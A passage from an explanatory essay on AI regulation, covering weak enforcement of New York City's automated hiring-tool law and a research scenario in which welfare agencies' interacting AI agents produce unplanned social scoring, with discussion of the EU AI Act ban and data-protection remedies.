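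The city's regulator was poorly placed to detect violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the city's law on automated hiring tools. The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, three-quarters of the calls did not reach the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations.

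Enforcement that relies on complaints suits obvious problems, such as a shop that overcharges. A rejected applicant can't complain about a hiring tool she doesn't know about, and failing to notify her about it is itself a violation. Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results, since a low impact ratio could support a disparate impact claim.

New York's experience is therefore stronger evidence against weak enforcement than against auditing. The city could require every large employer to declare whether it uses a scoring tool and, if it thinks the law doesn't apply, to explain briefly why. Inspectors could then check a random sample. Auditors should also test the cut-off score an employer uses rather than the median score. But even a well-enforced law would cover only some kinds of bias, and an employer could pass the audit by choosing people at random.

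### Social scoring that nobody designed

All these rules assume that somebody has built or bought a scorer. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) describe how a social scoring system could emerge without anyone planning it. They imagine a welfare state whose agencies use AI agents (systems that act with little supervision) to check claims and investigate fraud.

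One agent labels a claimant "high risk", perhaps because of her postcode and household size. It passes the label to other agencies without the data or the margin of error behind it. Their agents treat the label as a fact about her, like her age. Because they learned from similar data, they also tend to reach the same conclusion themselves, so their verdicts appear to confirm one another. She then faces more checks when she looks for work or files her taxes, and those checks add more suspicious-looking records to her file.

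The apparent agreement can be misleading. Suppose 5% of claimants commit fraud, and each agency's system flags 80% of them along with 20% of honest claimants. Someone with one flag has about a 17% chance of having committed fraud. Three flags from independent systems would raise that to 77%. But if two of the agencies copied the first one's flag, the chance is still 17%, even though the claimant's file shows three flags.

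Darius and colleagues know of no welfare system that already uses interacting agents, and they present their scenario as a possibility rather than a forecast. They base parts of it on SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that a court found unlawful in 2020. SyRI's operators used it only in poor neighbourhoods, and other agencies could receive its risk reports. Agents could also make the burden of surveillance more unequal, because wealthy people could keep their own AI agents away from government data, while people who depend on housing aid or subsidised school materials would leave records every time they used them.

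Whether the EU's ban would apply depends partly on what counts as the system. The Commission's phrase "intended or used" helps the claimant, because an agency could break the ban by using a label for social scoring even if the supplier never intended that. The agency also can't excuse itself by saying that someone else produced the label. If it cut her housing benefit because of a label based on unrelated data about her social life, the ban could well cover that.

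The ban would be much harder to apply to the network as a whole. Each agency could say that its agent checked for fraud in one programme, used relevant data, and imposed only a small burden. The harm comes from the agents' combined effects, which no agency chose and none may be able to see. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act generally assumes that a system has clear boundaries and that regulators can divide responsibility among the people who supply and use it. Both assumptions become weaker when agents act on one another's outputs.

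The 2026 amendments already prohibit AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. A supplier can break this rule unintentionally if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A similar clause for social scoring would give suppliers a reason to test how their agents behave when connected to other agents. The clause would have to define the outcome carefully, because an illegal image is easier to recognise than a pattern spread across ten agencies' decisions.

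For now, the claimant might do better under data protection law. If other agencies drew strongly on the first agency's label, the CJEU's reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that producing the label could itself be an automated decision. She could also ask each agency what data it held about her and where the data came from. But she would first have to suspect that the label existed, and the people SyRI flagged were not told.
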